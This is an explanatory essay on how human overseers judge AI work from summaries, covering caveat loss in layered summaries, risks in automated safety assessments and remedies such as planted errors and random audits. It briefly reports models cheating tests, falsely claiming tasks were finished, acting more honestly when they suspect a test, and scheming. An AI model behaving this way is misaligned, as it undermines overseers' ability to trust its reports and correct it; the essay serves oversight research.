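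A reviewer may find it easier to judge how thorough she was than whether the code meets every requirement, because she can remember whether she ran the code twice or ten times. To judge the code, she would also need to know about problems she hasn't found. Similarly, an overseer who has read only a summary might accurately report how carefully she read it and still be wrong about the agent's work.

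However, participants gave these ratings after finishing each task. Those who had found and fixed a defect had good reason to say they had been thorough, so their higher ratings may partly reflect that success. That would make the ratings less useful for predicting which reviews had missed something. The average rating for missed defects, 3.49, is also above the middle of the scale, so even by this better measure, people who had missed a defect tended to think they had checked fairly well.

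## Research review and safety assessments that rest on summaries

A programmer who doubts an agent's code can read it, but someone judging a large body of AI-run research may be several summaries away from the nearest experiment, because the report she reads condenses other reports. Each summary can omit a caveat, so the final report can mislead her even if every summary was reasonable.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a new model. An agent tests whether the model lies to users about failed tasks. It runs 2,000 conversations and finds lies in 1 per cent of them. But in 900 of the conversations, the model wrote that it might be being tested, so it may have been more honest than usual. The agent mentions this on page seven of a ten-page report. A second model condenses 40 such reports into twelve pages, and a third turns those into a two-page overview for the director who will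 decide. The overview may say that the model lied in 1 per cent of conversations and omit that it often suspected a test.

### Summarising a book in layers

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), an early OpenAI experiment, used the same structure on novels. Its models, from the GPT-3 family, could take in only a few pages at a time, so a program cut each book into short passages and the model summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries in groups, typically of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. They repeated this step until one summary covered the whole book.

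People trained the model by writing sample summaries and choosing the better of two attempts. They judged each summary only against the text the model had worked from, which at the higher layers consisted of other summaries. They did not have to read the book, which would have made each judgement cost over 50 times as much. But without reading it, they could give high marks to a summary that faithfully repeated another summary's mistakes.

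Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Slightly over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, but on average its summaries were significantly worse than those written by people. Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than ratings for any of the separate steps, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulate from layer to layer. A manager who checked each step on its own would therefore have overrated the final summary.

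Another of their tests comes closer to measuring how much is lost in one layer of summarizing. A model answered questions about books and film scripts using either the final summary or the longer set of summaries one layer below. It scored 18.5 with the final summary and 21.0 with the layer below, on a measure of how closely its answers matched the reference answers. The lower layer naturally contained more because it was longer, but a person who reads only the final summary misses the same material.

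Some errors arose because the model was given only one passage at a time. When someone in *Pride and Prejudice* asks for a character's hand for a dance, the model reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also describe a kind of omission that careful work at each step can't prevent. A novel may show resentment building through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary, though together they form a major theme. Similarly, a model might behave slightly better in each of 40 experiments whenever it suspects it is being tested. If every report leaves this out as a minor oddity, no later summary can recover the pattern.

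An advantage of the layers is that, if someone keeps the intermediate summaries, a reader can trace a surprising fact in the final version back to the original passage. This helps her check the claims in the final version but gives her no starting point for finding claims it omits.

Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need this method for a single book. Research still produces layers of summaries, because many agents write separate reports that somebody has to combine.

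### How caveats disappear

Suppose each layer keeps a given caveat with probability 0.9. This figure is invented, and fairly generous. After three layers:

chance that the caveat survives = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

If the original research had ten such caveats, the director would see about seven of them on average. The chance that all ten reached her would be 4 per cent, compared with 35 per cent after a single layer.

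The calculation assumes that surviving one layer makes a caveat neither more nor less likely to survive the next. If that is wrong, the true survival rate could be higher or lower. A model that applies the same standard at every layer might drop the minor caveats at the first and keep the prominent ones throughout, in which case up to 90 per cent would survive all three. But a caveat may also shrink from a paragraph to a clause, and then have to fit into a summary with caveats from 39 other reports. If the probabilities of surviving the three layers were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, only about a quarter of the caveats would reach the director.

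AI agents can also pass false claims upwards. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that carry out research, that when agents pass results to one another, a later agent may treat an earlier agent's unsupported claim as a premise. After several rounds of fluent agreement, the claim's origin is hard to trace. In research the survey cites, even leading models identified the step at which a team of agents had gone wrong only about 14 per cent of the time.

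### Safety assessments from automated research

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One plan for more powerful systems is to have AI agents do a growing share of this research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this plan could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. The four researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

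Under the proposed plan, each generation of agents helps to assess the next. The result is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). At first, people choose the research questions and combine the evidence. Later, agents do more of both, and people review the results much as a funding body reviews work it has paid for.

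Researchers can't test a powerful model by giving it a real chance to cause serious harm, so they have to judge how it will behave after release from indirect evidence, such as its answers in honesty tests. Bowkis and colleagues think people are systematically bad at this sort of judgement. In most sciences, later work corrects mistakes. Physicists, for example, gave up the ether, a substance they had thought carried light, after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. But an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

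Bowkis and colleagues argue that an AI's mistakes would be harder to find than a human researcher's. Their first reason is that AIs are trained for human approval. If developers reward research that looks right to reviewers, the training removes mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Suppose a model's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. If training removes 72 of those 80 and none of the others, 28 errors remain, of which reviewers would notice 8. The reports are much more accurate, but reviewers now catch only 29 per cent of the errors instead of 80 per cent.

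In this example, though, 20 errors still get past the reviewers. Training for approval makes review less informative, but it would make the approved research worse only if it also taught the model new kinds of errors that reviewers tend to approve, or if reviewers became less careful because they were finding so few errors.

Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Anyone who thought to check the file name could fix this in seconds, but a summary of the results would be unlikely to mention it.

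A third difficulty is that separate studies can share a mistake. Agents built from the same model have the same training and may make the same assumptions. Suppose the director starts out thinking that a new model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. She reads summaries of ten studies, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the studies are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1, and the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, so that they would all get the same result, they count as one study. The odds are then only 2 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe is 33 per cent. The director can therefore be badly overconfident even if no single study is wrong. She could notice the problem if the summaries described each study's methods, but these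 are among the first things a short summary leaves out.

Agents can also produce far more research than people can, so an assessment may draw on more studies than anyone could check for shared assumptions. Eventually, the research may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

Little of this argument rests on measurement.

| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Models cheat or misreport their work on very hard tasks | Measured by their developers |
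| Training for approval leaves the errors reviewers miss | Argued |
| Agents make mistakes that reviewers do not expect | Argued, with an example |
| Agents' studies share more hidden assumptions than people's do | Argued |
| A larger body of evidence hides more of these connections | Argued |
| Reviewers approve a convincing but wrong safety assessment | Argued |

On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and in 29 per cent of attempts GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. Both models now have successors. These results show that models can produce misleading work under pressure, but not that reviewers believe it, and Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. The programmers who confidently submitted code with silent defects are better evidence that people miss errors, though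 nobody compared an agent's errors with a person's.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) comes closest to an empirical reply. In the study, AI agents worked on reducing ten known alignment failures. The comparison group was 28 people who each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on the failure in question. The study supports the more hopeful view that agents can do useful alignment research when a benchmark or an automated audit can score the result. But the paper acknowledges that its findings may not extend to the open-ended research that worries Bowkis's group, and that its scores are only a proxy for how a model behaves in use. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much alignment research can be scored this way.

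Companies do get some feedback before a catastrophe, since developers can learn from incidents like the 44 in METR's catalogue. This would help with mistakes that show up first as small failures, but not with a model that behaved well until it was powerful enough for a failure to be irreversible. The safety assessment is supposed to rule out that case.

Researchers could test the comparison between human and AI errors directly by giving reviewers human-written and AI-written studies with known mistakes and counting how many mistakes the reviewers find in each. Until someone does, it is reasonable to treat the argument as a plausible warning, with no estimate of how likely the outcome is.

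### What a sign-off records

Most AI research systems still have a person approve the work at some point, such as before running a laboratory experiment or submitting a paper. Ding and colleagues object that the approval is often the only thing recorded. If the record contains only the word "accepted", nobody can later tell whether the reviewer examined the work before approving it. Companies often describe a person's involvement as a safeguard without specifying what that person checks, what she sees or how often she is right.

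Reviewers who want to look more closely often cannot. Of the 24 working systems whose papers the survey examined in full, about 83 per cent had released their code, but only 38 per cent had released the execution traces or the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run. Without either, an outsider can read the program but cannot find out what happened in the run behind the published result. The sample is small and covers public systems, mainly for research on AI itself. A company's own reviewers may have access to unpublished records.

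A reviewer's access to information can matter as much as her care. Ding and colleagues describe a study by Wang and Wang (2026) in which people supervised a coding agent from its visible output alone. They never got it to complete a full task, because many different faults in the code could produce the same visible problem. Once they had information about the code itself, the work began to converge on a solution. A director who reads a two-page overview is further removed from the experiments than those supervisors were from the code.

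The survey ranks checks by how hard it is for a wrong result to pass them. Proof-checking programs come first, followed by tests that a computer can run and then by physical experiments or simulations. Expert judgement is sixth of eight, and a model's opinion of its own work is last. The ranking suggests which parts of a safety assessment the director needs to understand herself. She can rely on a claim that has passed a proof checker, as long as the formal statement means what the summary says it means. She needs to understand the evidence when a claim rests on judgement, because that is where relying on a summary is riskiest.

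### Illusions of understanding in science

Scientists already had more literature than they could read before AI agents began to write reports. Messeri and Crockett (2024) accept this in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, which examines several roles that scientists hope AI will play, including an "Oracle" that reads and summarises the literature for them. But they worry that scientists who rely on such tools may produce more while understanding less, without noticing that they understand less.

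Part of the worry is that other people's knowledge can apparently give someone an illusion of explanatory depth. In one experiment that Messeri and Crockett cite, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better, although they had no basis for this. A director who reads that her research team now knows why a model refuses certain requests may feel that she knows too.

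Messeri and Crockett also describe an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those that suit their AI tools. Forty reports on a model's safety can look comprehensive even if they all cover only failures that an agent can measure automatically. Reading the reports in full would not correct this mistake, because the missing research is not in any of them. The director would need a list of possible failures drawn up independently of the reports.

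Another critic, Cruz (2026), compares language models with calculators in *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*. Calculators may have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but they did little harm to our shared understanding of arithmetic because they follow exact rules that anyone can look up. Language models, by contrast, give plausible answers whose sources are often unclear, and people use them for work that requires critical thinking. Cruz expects people who hand over that work to get worse at it, but says some uses need not undermine understanding if people choose deliberately which parts of their thinking to replace.

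Cruz's case relies partly on the outdated claim that language models cannot reason because they lack logical consistency. Models now write long proofs that proof-checking programs accept. But the concern about readers doesn't depend on this claim, because a director can fail to understand a correct argument as easily as a wrong one.

The predicted loss of skill is also uncertain. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a theoretical review suggesting that relying on AI can erode particular learned skills, while basic mental abilities are probably more resilient. That would be reassuring about people's general intelligence but less so about oversight, because finding the weak point in an experimental record is a learned skill.

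*All illusions are wrong, but some are useful* responds to an article by Shiffrin and colleagues (2026) on illusions of knowledge in science. It argues that theories always involve some illusion, that many illusions are useful, and that they become a problem only when scientists grow complacent and stop trying to improve their understanding. This is a fair point about a summary that a scientist uses to begin further work. A decision to release a model is different, because assessors often stop looking at that point.

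These are mostly arguments about what could happen to science. The experiments behind them include some where people searched the internet and others where they used AI to learn or answer test questions. Those experiments do not show whether scientists who switch to AI summaries come to understand their own field less well.

### Requiring authors to explain their work

Some theoretical computer scientists have stopped assuming that authors understand their own papers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, requires authors to submit a video with every paper for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, and that authors can now do so without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. They might then be unable to answer basic questions at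 the conference, which exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another.

The programme committee also feared receiving too many papers to discuss properly. The 2025 and 2026 meetings each drew about 800 submissions, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC limited each author to five papers, but its public list still shows 1,665.

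STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear in the video and spend 20 to 30 minutes explaining the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. The video can't correct the paper or add a missing proof, because the paper remains the main thing under review. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

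The rule makes authors demonstrate their understanding, which is more informative than asking whether they understand. It also puts most of the work on the authors. If each 25-minute video had one viewer on the committee, the 99 members would spend about seven hours each. But a recorded talk is weaker evidence than a live one, since an author could rehearse an explanation written by a model and never have to answer a question. Reviewers may also be too impressed by a good speaker, like the students who thought they had learned more from a confident lecturer. The video is a kind of summary, so a clear one might leave reviewers overconfident about a proof they haven't read.

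The committee calls its new policies experiments and intends to keep those that work. STOC's *Call for Papers* schedules decisions for February 2027, so there are no results yet. A company could adopt a similar rule for safety assessments by requiring the person who signs one to explain, without notes, what the evidence is and how it could be wrong. Unlike a conference speaker, the signer could take questions from colleagues who had read some of the original reports.

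### Five full reports or forty summaries

The best defence of summaries is that without them, the material would often go unread. Anthropic's staff already read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that automated monitors flag, and banning summaries would not give them time to read the rest. A director who reads a summary of every report can also notice that two studies contradict each other, which she would probably miss if she read only a few reports in full.

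An invented case shows what she gains and loses. Forty reports contain one serious error each. In the time available, the director can either read five reports in full, with an 80 per cent chance of catching each error, or read summaries of all 40, with a 30 per cent chance. On average:

| | Five full reports | Forty summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 4 | 12 |
| Errors missed in reports she passes as reviewed | 1 | 28 |
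| Errors in reports everyone knows are unread | 35 | 0 |

The reviewer catches three times as many errors with the summaries as without them, and she would still catch more with them at any detection rate above 10 per cent. But she also misses 28 errors in reports that her colleagues believe somebody has checked.

Which policy is better depends on what the company does with the unread reports. Let an error in a report marked as reviewed cost 1, and an error in a report marked as unread cost c, including the cost of any delay. Reading five reports in full then costs 1 + 35c and reading the summaries costs 28, so full reading is better when:

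c < 27/35, or about 0.77

If the company will rely on all 40 reports whatever the director does, c is close to 1 and she should read the summaries. If it can set the unread reports aside, rerun the experiments or wait, c may be well below 0.77 and she should read the five reports in full. She should also read in full any report that could settle the decision by itself, even if she never sees some of the others as a result.

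The director could avoid much of this trade-off by reading all 40 summaries and marking each report "summary read only". If her colleagues were as cautious with these reports as with unread ones, the harm would be 28c, which is always less than if she read five in full. Most of the harm in the second column therefore comes from calling the reports reviewed. But the director has to accept the label too, and after reading 40 clear summaries she may feel that she knows more than it suggests.

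The two policies also lead her to different conclusions about the reports she hasn't checked. If she picks the five at random and finds errors in four, she has good reason to distrust the whole batch and send it back. If she finds 12 errors in 40 summaries, she may conclude that the other 28 reports are sound. If she knew that she catches only 30 per cent of errors, she could correct for this by estimating the total as 12 / 0.3 = 40, but she can't learn that rate from the summaries.

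## What makes reviewers' self-judgement more accurate

If the director knew what share of errors she catches, she could correct for the ones she misses. Researchers have tried several ways to give readers a better idea of what they have missed. These methods can lower a reviewer's confidence, make her confidence a better guide to which work she has misjudged, or help her catch more errors.

A warning that makes a reviewer equally less sure of every change might correct her overconfidence without showing her which changes to check again. Even if she knows where to look, she still has to recognise what is wrong.

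### Writing from memory after a delay

Readers judge their understanding more accurately if they first write something about the text from memory. In *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts*, Thiede, Anderson and Therriault (2003) had 66 students read six encyclopedia texts. One group read all six and then, seeing only the titles, wrote five keywords for each text that captured its essence. A second group wrote the keywords straight after reading each text, and a third wrote none. All the students then rated their understanding of each text and took a test.

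*Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* (Engelen, Camp and colleagues, 2018) reports that students who wrote keywords after a delay judged their own understanding more accurately than those who wrote none. Mean gamma, which measures how well students could tell which texts they understood better, was about 0.70 with keywords and 0.27 without. Given two texts, a student's chance of correctly saying which she understood better was therefore about 85 per cent with keywords and 64 per cent without.

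The delay matters because it lets the text fade from short-term memory. Straight after reading about the Norse settlements, a student can list "Iceland", "Greenland" and "ships" even if she did not follow why the settlements declined, so the task feels about equally easy for every text. After she has read several more texts, she has to rely on what she understood well enough to remember. Some lists are then much harder to write than others, which helps her see which texts she understood badly. All three groups rated their understanding only at the end, so the benefit came from delaying the writing rather than the rating.

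The students could then choose texts to reread before a second test. Those who had written keywords after a delay chose texts on which they had averaged 27 per cent in the first test and skipped those on which they had averaged 78 per cent. For students who had written no keywords, the averages were 44 and 55 per cent. The groups had scored about the same on the first test and chose similar numbers of texts. But on new questions in the second test, the delayed group scored 66 per cent, compared with 55 for students who had written no keywords and 51 for those who had written them immediately. Better self-judgement seems to have helped the delayed group learn more by guiding their choice of what to reread.

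A gamma of 0.70 is too much to expect in general, since it was among the highest reported and came from only 22 students. A later meta-analysis combined 28 effects from 2,236 school and university students. It covered delayed keywords, summaries and diagrams, as well as rereading, drawing maps of a text's concepts, explaining the text to oneself while reading, and learning what kind of test to expect. Mean relative accuracy was 0.14 without these exercises and 0.41 with them, a medium-sized improvement (Hedges' g of 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.60). Adjusting for possible unpublished studies with weak results lowered g only to 0.41. The exercises improved understanding itself much less (g of 0.13).

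Explaining a text to oneself had no reliable effect across two studies, whose results conflicted. Delayed writing and diagrams helped university students about twice as much as schoolchildren. Telling readers to expect questions about connections between ideas, and showing them examples, tended to help most. Griffin and colleagues found that this worked even when readers learned about the questions after finishing the texts, so it changes how people judge their understanding as well as how they read. It takes very little time. A company could show its reviewers a few sample questions, such as "Could this change ever skip an invoice?", before asking how well they understand a change.

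### Writing a summary and reading one

Writing a summary from memory has a similar benefit to writing keywords. *Summarizing can improve metacomprehension accuracy* (Thiede and Anderson, 2003) compared students who wrote summaries immediately, after a delay or not at all. Engelen and colleagues report that delayed writing raised mean gamma from 0.28 to 0.60.

Reading something ready-made does not seem to have this benefit. In other experiments, students who read a list of keywords or just thought about a text judged their own understanding no more accurately than usual. Drawing their own concept maps made students' judgements more accurate, but receiving finished maps did not. An AI summary is also ready-made. The engineer who reads it doesn't have to put the agent's actions into her own words, so she misses a chance to find out whether she can.

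The engineer could still write a paragraph from memory after reading the AI summary, but this would mainly test how well she knows the summary. If she had read part of the record as well, writing from memory could also show her how well she understood that part.

Managers may find it hard to judge a reviewer's understanding from what the reviewer wrote, as teachers do with their pupils. Engelen and colleagues asked 14 teachers how well each pupil had understood six short texts. The teachers based some of their judgements partly on keywords or summaries the pupil had written. Their relative accuracy was −0.02, no better than chance, and the keywords and summaries did not help. In a second experiment, teachers who did not know whose work they were judging had an accuracy of 0.23 with keywords and −0.10 with summaries.

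The tests' low reliability may have lowered the correlation, but it can't explain a result near zero. Each test had only five questions, and average reliability was 0.36, so even a perfect judge would have reached a correlation of only about 0.6. Teachers are usually good at judging how well a pupil does overall, with an average correlation of 0.63 across 75 studies. As with the earlier findings on readers' own confidence, it seems easier to tell who generally does well than which text a person has misunderstood. The writer also knows how hard it was to recall each text, which a teacher can't see from the finished page.

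Writing can also create false confidence. Noushad and colleagues asked 31 optometry students to think aloud while filling in cause-and-effect diagrams of texts they had read. Students who judged themselves inaccurately entered more wrong answers, which probably made them overconfident. An empty box is an obvious sign of a gap, but a student who fills it with a wrong answer may think she knows the material. A reviewer who writes a confident but mistaken account of an agent's work could have the same problem unless somebody checks the account against the record.

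### A confidence rating is not enough

Judging one's own comprehension does not by itself seem to improve learning, so adding the question "How well do you understand this change?" to an approval form may not help reviewers understand the change better, though it would take less effort than any writing. In *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts* (Hausman and Kubik, 2023), 210 adults read five short passages about minerals. Some then rated how well they had understood each of 12 ideas, some silently recalled the passages, some did both and the rest did neither. A week later, the participants answered questions about those ideas.

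People who had only read the passages got 36 per cent right, and the other three groups together got 41 per cent. The difference could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a moderate benefit. Silent recall did not clearly make the ratings more accurate either (mean gamma was 0.21 with it and 0.16 without). Participants spent only about 20 seconds recalling each passage and may have stopped as soon as it felt familiar, which is harder to do when they have to write something down.

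Hausman and Kubik gave participants no chance to reread, whereas Thiede's students learned more by rereading the texts they had understood badly. Rating her own understanding is more likely to help an engineer if a low rating leads her to open the record.

### Questions the summary cannot answer

A good question can expose a gap that a reader has overlooked. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. Some explanations were circular, such as one that said candy gives off light when crushed because crushing it can produce light. People found these explanations more satisfying, but not easier to understand, when they contained technical terms, such as colliding "charged leptons". They assumed that the unfamiliar words filled the gap in the explanation.

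In one experiment, participants tried to answer a follow-up question that required information missing from the circular explanations. Afterwards, the jargon made less difference to how satisfying they found those explanations. There was no such detectable change for complete explanations. In another experiment, participants wrote their own explanations and then rated the original circular ones again. On average, their ratings fell by 0.42 points for explanations with jargon and rose by 0.13 for those without. This is better than a general loss of confidence because the ratings fell where they had been too high. However, participants were rating the explanations, not their own understanding.

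The engineer might likewise be satisfied to read that the agent "optimised the query's execution plan", and notice the gap in her understanding only when somebody asked her why the query had been slow.

She could also write down what she expects a good repair to include before she opens the summary. For a billing job, she might list the kinds of customer affected and the test she wants for each. She would then be more likely to notice if the summary leaves out customers with two accounts. Two findings support this indirectly. The headache specialists noticed missing doses because they knew what a good answer should contain, and AI summaries of products influenced people most when they came before other information. But neither study asked people to write a list first, so the benefit for overseers is a guess.

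### Changing the summary

A summary's designer can list the agent's assumptions, link each claim to the record and state what the summary leaves out. Listed assumptions and links helped reviewers of one agent find errors faster, though the reviewers were also more confident when they missed an error. Stated omissions are useful if they are specific. The engineer would have changed her decision if she had read "one failing test was switched off", but would have learned nothing new from "some details omitted".

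General warnings have had weak effects. In the first experiment by Withall and colleagues, with 229 adults, some people read a version of the introduction to natural selection that ended by warning that most non-experts don't understand the subject well. Their confidence rose by 11.8 points out of 100, compared with 13.9 points for people who read it without the warning. The 2.1-point difference was not significant, and the data are consistent with the warning having any effect from raising confidence slightly to lowering it by about 5 points. The experiment did not test knowledge, so it can't show whether confidence should have fallen.

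Telling readers that a topic is complex has sometimes worked better. In *You'd Better Ask an Expert* (2014), undergraduates read easy or difficult health texts that described knowledge of the topic as complex, described it as simple, or didn't mention its complexity. Easy texts made readers rely more on their own decisions, but the effect was smaller when readers considered the topic complex.

Telling readers that experts disagree had mixed results. Bromme, Britt and colleagues (2013), in *Easy to Understand but Difficult to Decide*, found that controversy did not weaken the effect of easy wording on self-reliance. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* describes the same experiment slightly more favourably. In its account, controversy reduced agreement and readers' trust in their own decisions, but did not affect credibility or the wish for an expert. Both accounts can be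 true if controversy made readers more cautious about easy and difficult texts alike.

A stronger warning can make people more sceptical without removing the persuasive advantage of easy texts. *Watch Out* (Scharrer et al., 2022) gave 41 people without medical training short texts that made invented health claims. Labels saying that fact-checkers disputed the content made readers agree less, find the texts less credible and want more to consult an expert. Easy texts were still more persuasive than difficult ones, with or without a label.

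Teaching people about the problem did not help in the Cologne experiment with video summaries. Before the summaries, 77 of the 179 students watched a 4.5-minute animation about how easy wording can mislead people and what to do about it. Their ratings were not detectably different from those of the other students. The animation may have been too short, since videos that reduced other biases usually ran for half an hour or more. The study was also designed to detect medium-sized effects and could have missed a small one.

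A warning that appears on every summary doesn't help a reviewer choose which records to open, even if it is effective in other ways. Showing her arguments for and against an AI's answer gives her something specific to weigh, and in the earlier experiments this appeared to help people reject wrong answers.

### Learning one's score

Telling people how they did on a test lowers their confidence much more than a warning does. In Withall and colleagues' third experiment, overconfidence fell by more than 11 points among people who learned their own score and the average before reading, but hardly changed among the others.

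Learning their score made people's self-judgement more accurate by lowering their confidence. Average confidence fell by 4.4 points among people who learned their score and rose by 5.0 among those who did not, while both groups' test scores improved by similar amounts. In the second experiment, taking the test before reading, without learning the result, raised later scores from 10.5 to 11.6 out of 24 but did not change how much confidence rose. Average bias was 11.1 points among people who took this earlier test and 19.0 among those who did not. A company might therefore want to test reviewers and tell them their results.

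Participants took the same test before and after reading, so their first score was an unusually good guide to their second. A reviewer's score on last month's database changes may be a poorer guide to how well she understands today's network changes. Withall and colleagues also mention evidence that feedback on one task can affect people's confidence in unrelated ones, so a reviewer who scored badly on databases might start to doubt sound judgements about networks. The experiments measured overall bias but not relative accuracy, so they don't show whether feedback helps people identify what they have misunderstood.

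### Planted errors

Testing a reviewer on her actual reviewing is more useful to her than testing her general knowledge. A company can do this by planting known errors in her normal queue. Airport security systems similarly add fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. For software, the company could take a completed agent run, introduce a fault such as a disabled test, have the usual model summarise the record, and send the result for review. It would need to make sure nobody could release the faulty code.

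Suppose a reviewer sees 20 of these faults over several months, predicts that she has caught 16, and has actually caught 8. Her detection rate is 40 per cent and her overconfidence is 40 percentage points. With only 20 faults, the 95 per cent confidence interval for her detection rate is 19 to 64 per cent. If she also found 12 real errors in that time, the best estimate of the total number of real errors is 12 / 0.4 = 30, with an interval of 19 to 63.

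These estimates assume that planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. Designers can plant only the kinds of error they think of, and agents may make others. A reviewer who suspects a test may also be more careful than usual, which would inflate her detection rate. The company should use real errors from past incidents where it can, and plant errors infrequently.

Telling reviewers which errors they missed might help them find more. Programmers checking an agent's code resolved more silent defects after seeing the results of earlier tasks, but their confidence hardly changed. They had also had more practice by then, which could also explain the improvement.

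### What overseers have tried

The remedies that most clearly improve self-judgement come from research on students and general readers. Studies of people judging AI work have tested different remedies and mostly measured errors.

| Remedy | Who tried it | Effect on confidence | Effect on errors caught in AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed keywords or summaries | Students | Better guide to which texts they understood | Not measured |
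| Warnings about complexity or controversy | Students and other lay readers | Little or only partial change | Not measured |
| Learning one's score | General adults | Lower overall | Not measured |
| Study guide with blanks to fill in | Students | Did not rise, as it did after rereading | Not measured |
| Lists of assumptions, with links | 12 people judging an agent's answers | Higher, especially for missed errors | No clear change |
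| Arguments for and against | People judging AI answers | Slightly lower | Probably more caught |
| Results of earlier tasks | 36 programmers checking an agent's code | Hardly changed | More caught, perhaps through practice |

Companies could test whether the remedies for students also work for overseers. They could randomly assign some reviewers to write five keywords from memory before approving each batch of changes, then compare their ratings of their own understanding and the errors they missed with those of the other reviewers.

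### Rereading a random sample

A company can also measure how often its reviewers are wrong without improving their self-judgement. Suppose its reviewers approved 900 changes last quarter after reading only the summaries. Other engineers pick 50 of these at random and read the full records. They find that six of the changes are wrong, so the estimated error rate among approvals is 6 / 50 = 12 per cent.

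A sample of 50 leaves considerable uncertainty. With p for the error rate in the sample, n for the number of records read and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the Wilson interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Probably between 5.6 and 23.8 per cent of the 900 approved changes are wrong. That is about 50 to 214 changes, with a best estimate of 108.

Before they see the result, the reviewers should estimate how many of the 50 are wrong. Suppose they say two, or 4 per cent. If that were the true rate, a sample of 50 would contain six or more errors only about 1.4 per cent of the time. The reviewers were therefore almost certainly overconfident, by an estimated 8 percentage points. If they had said four, or 8 per cent, the audit could not have shown overconfidence, because 8 per cent is within the interval.

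The error rate among approvals differs from the share of faults that reviewers miss, so reviewers can miss most faults even when 88 per cent of the changes they approve are sound. Suppose the reviewers also rejected 100 changes that quarter, and 60 of those were faulty. They would have caught 60 faults and missed about 108, a miss rate of 108 / 168, or about 64 per cent. The confidence interval for the error rate implies a range of about 46 to 78 per cent for the miss rate.

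An audit can also show whether reviewers' confidence helps predict errors. If reviewers rated their confidence when they approved each change, the company can compare the ratings for the six wrong changes with those for the 44 sound ones. Six errors are too few for a firm answer, but combining several audits might give one. If reviewers were no less confident about the wrong changes, the company should stop using confidence to decide which records someone reads in full.

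The company has to choose the sample at random, after the approvals. If it rereads only changes that a reviewer doubted, it will learn nothing about errors in the changes she felt sure of. The engineers who read the full records may also miss some errors. If they catch 80 per cent, there were probably about 7.5 errors, not just the six they found, which is an error rate of 15 per cent.

Full reading takes time. The table assumes that each record takes an hour.

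| Records read in full | Errors found | 95% interval for the error rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 5.6% to 23.8% | 50 hours |
| 200 | 24 | 8.2% to 17.2% | 200 hours |
| 50 | 0 | 0% to 7.1% | 50 hours |

If reading a summary takes five minutes, the 900 approvals took 75 hours. Auditing 50 records in full, at an hour each, would bring the total to 125 hours, compared with 900 hours for reading every record. Spending a minute writing keywords for each change would add only 15 hours, but it would not measure the error rate.

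Random audits are much less useful for rare disasters. Even if an audit of 50 records found no errors, as many as one approval in 14 might still be wrong. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 were wrong, the company would have to read more than 3,800 records and find no errors. Where a single mistake could be catastrophic, it would do better to spend those hours reading the most dangerous changes in full before approving them.
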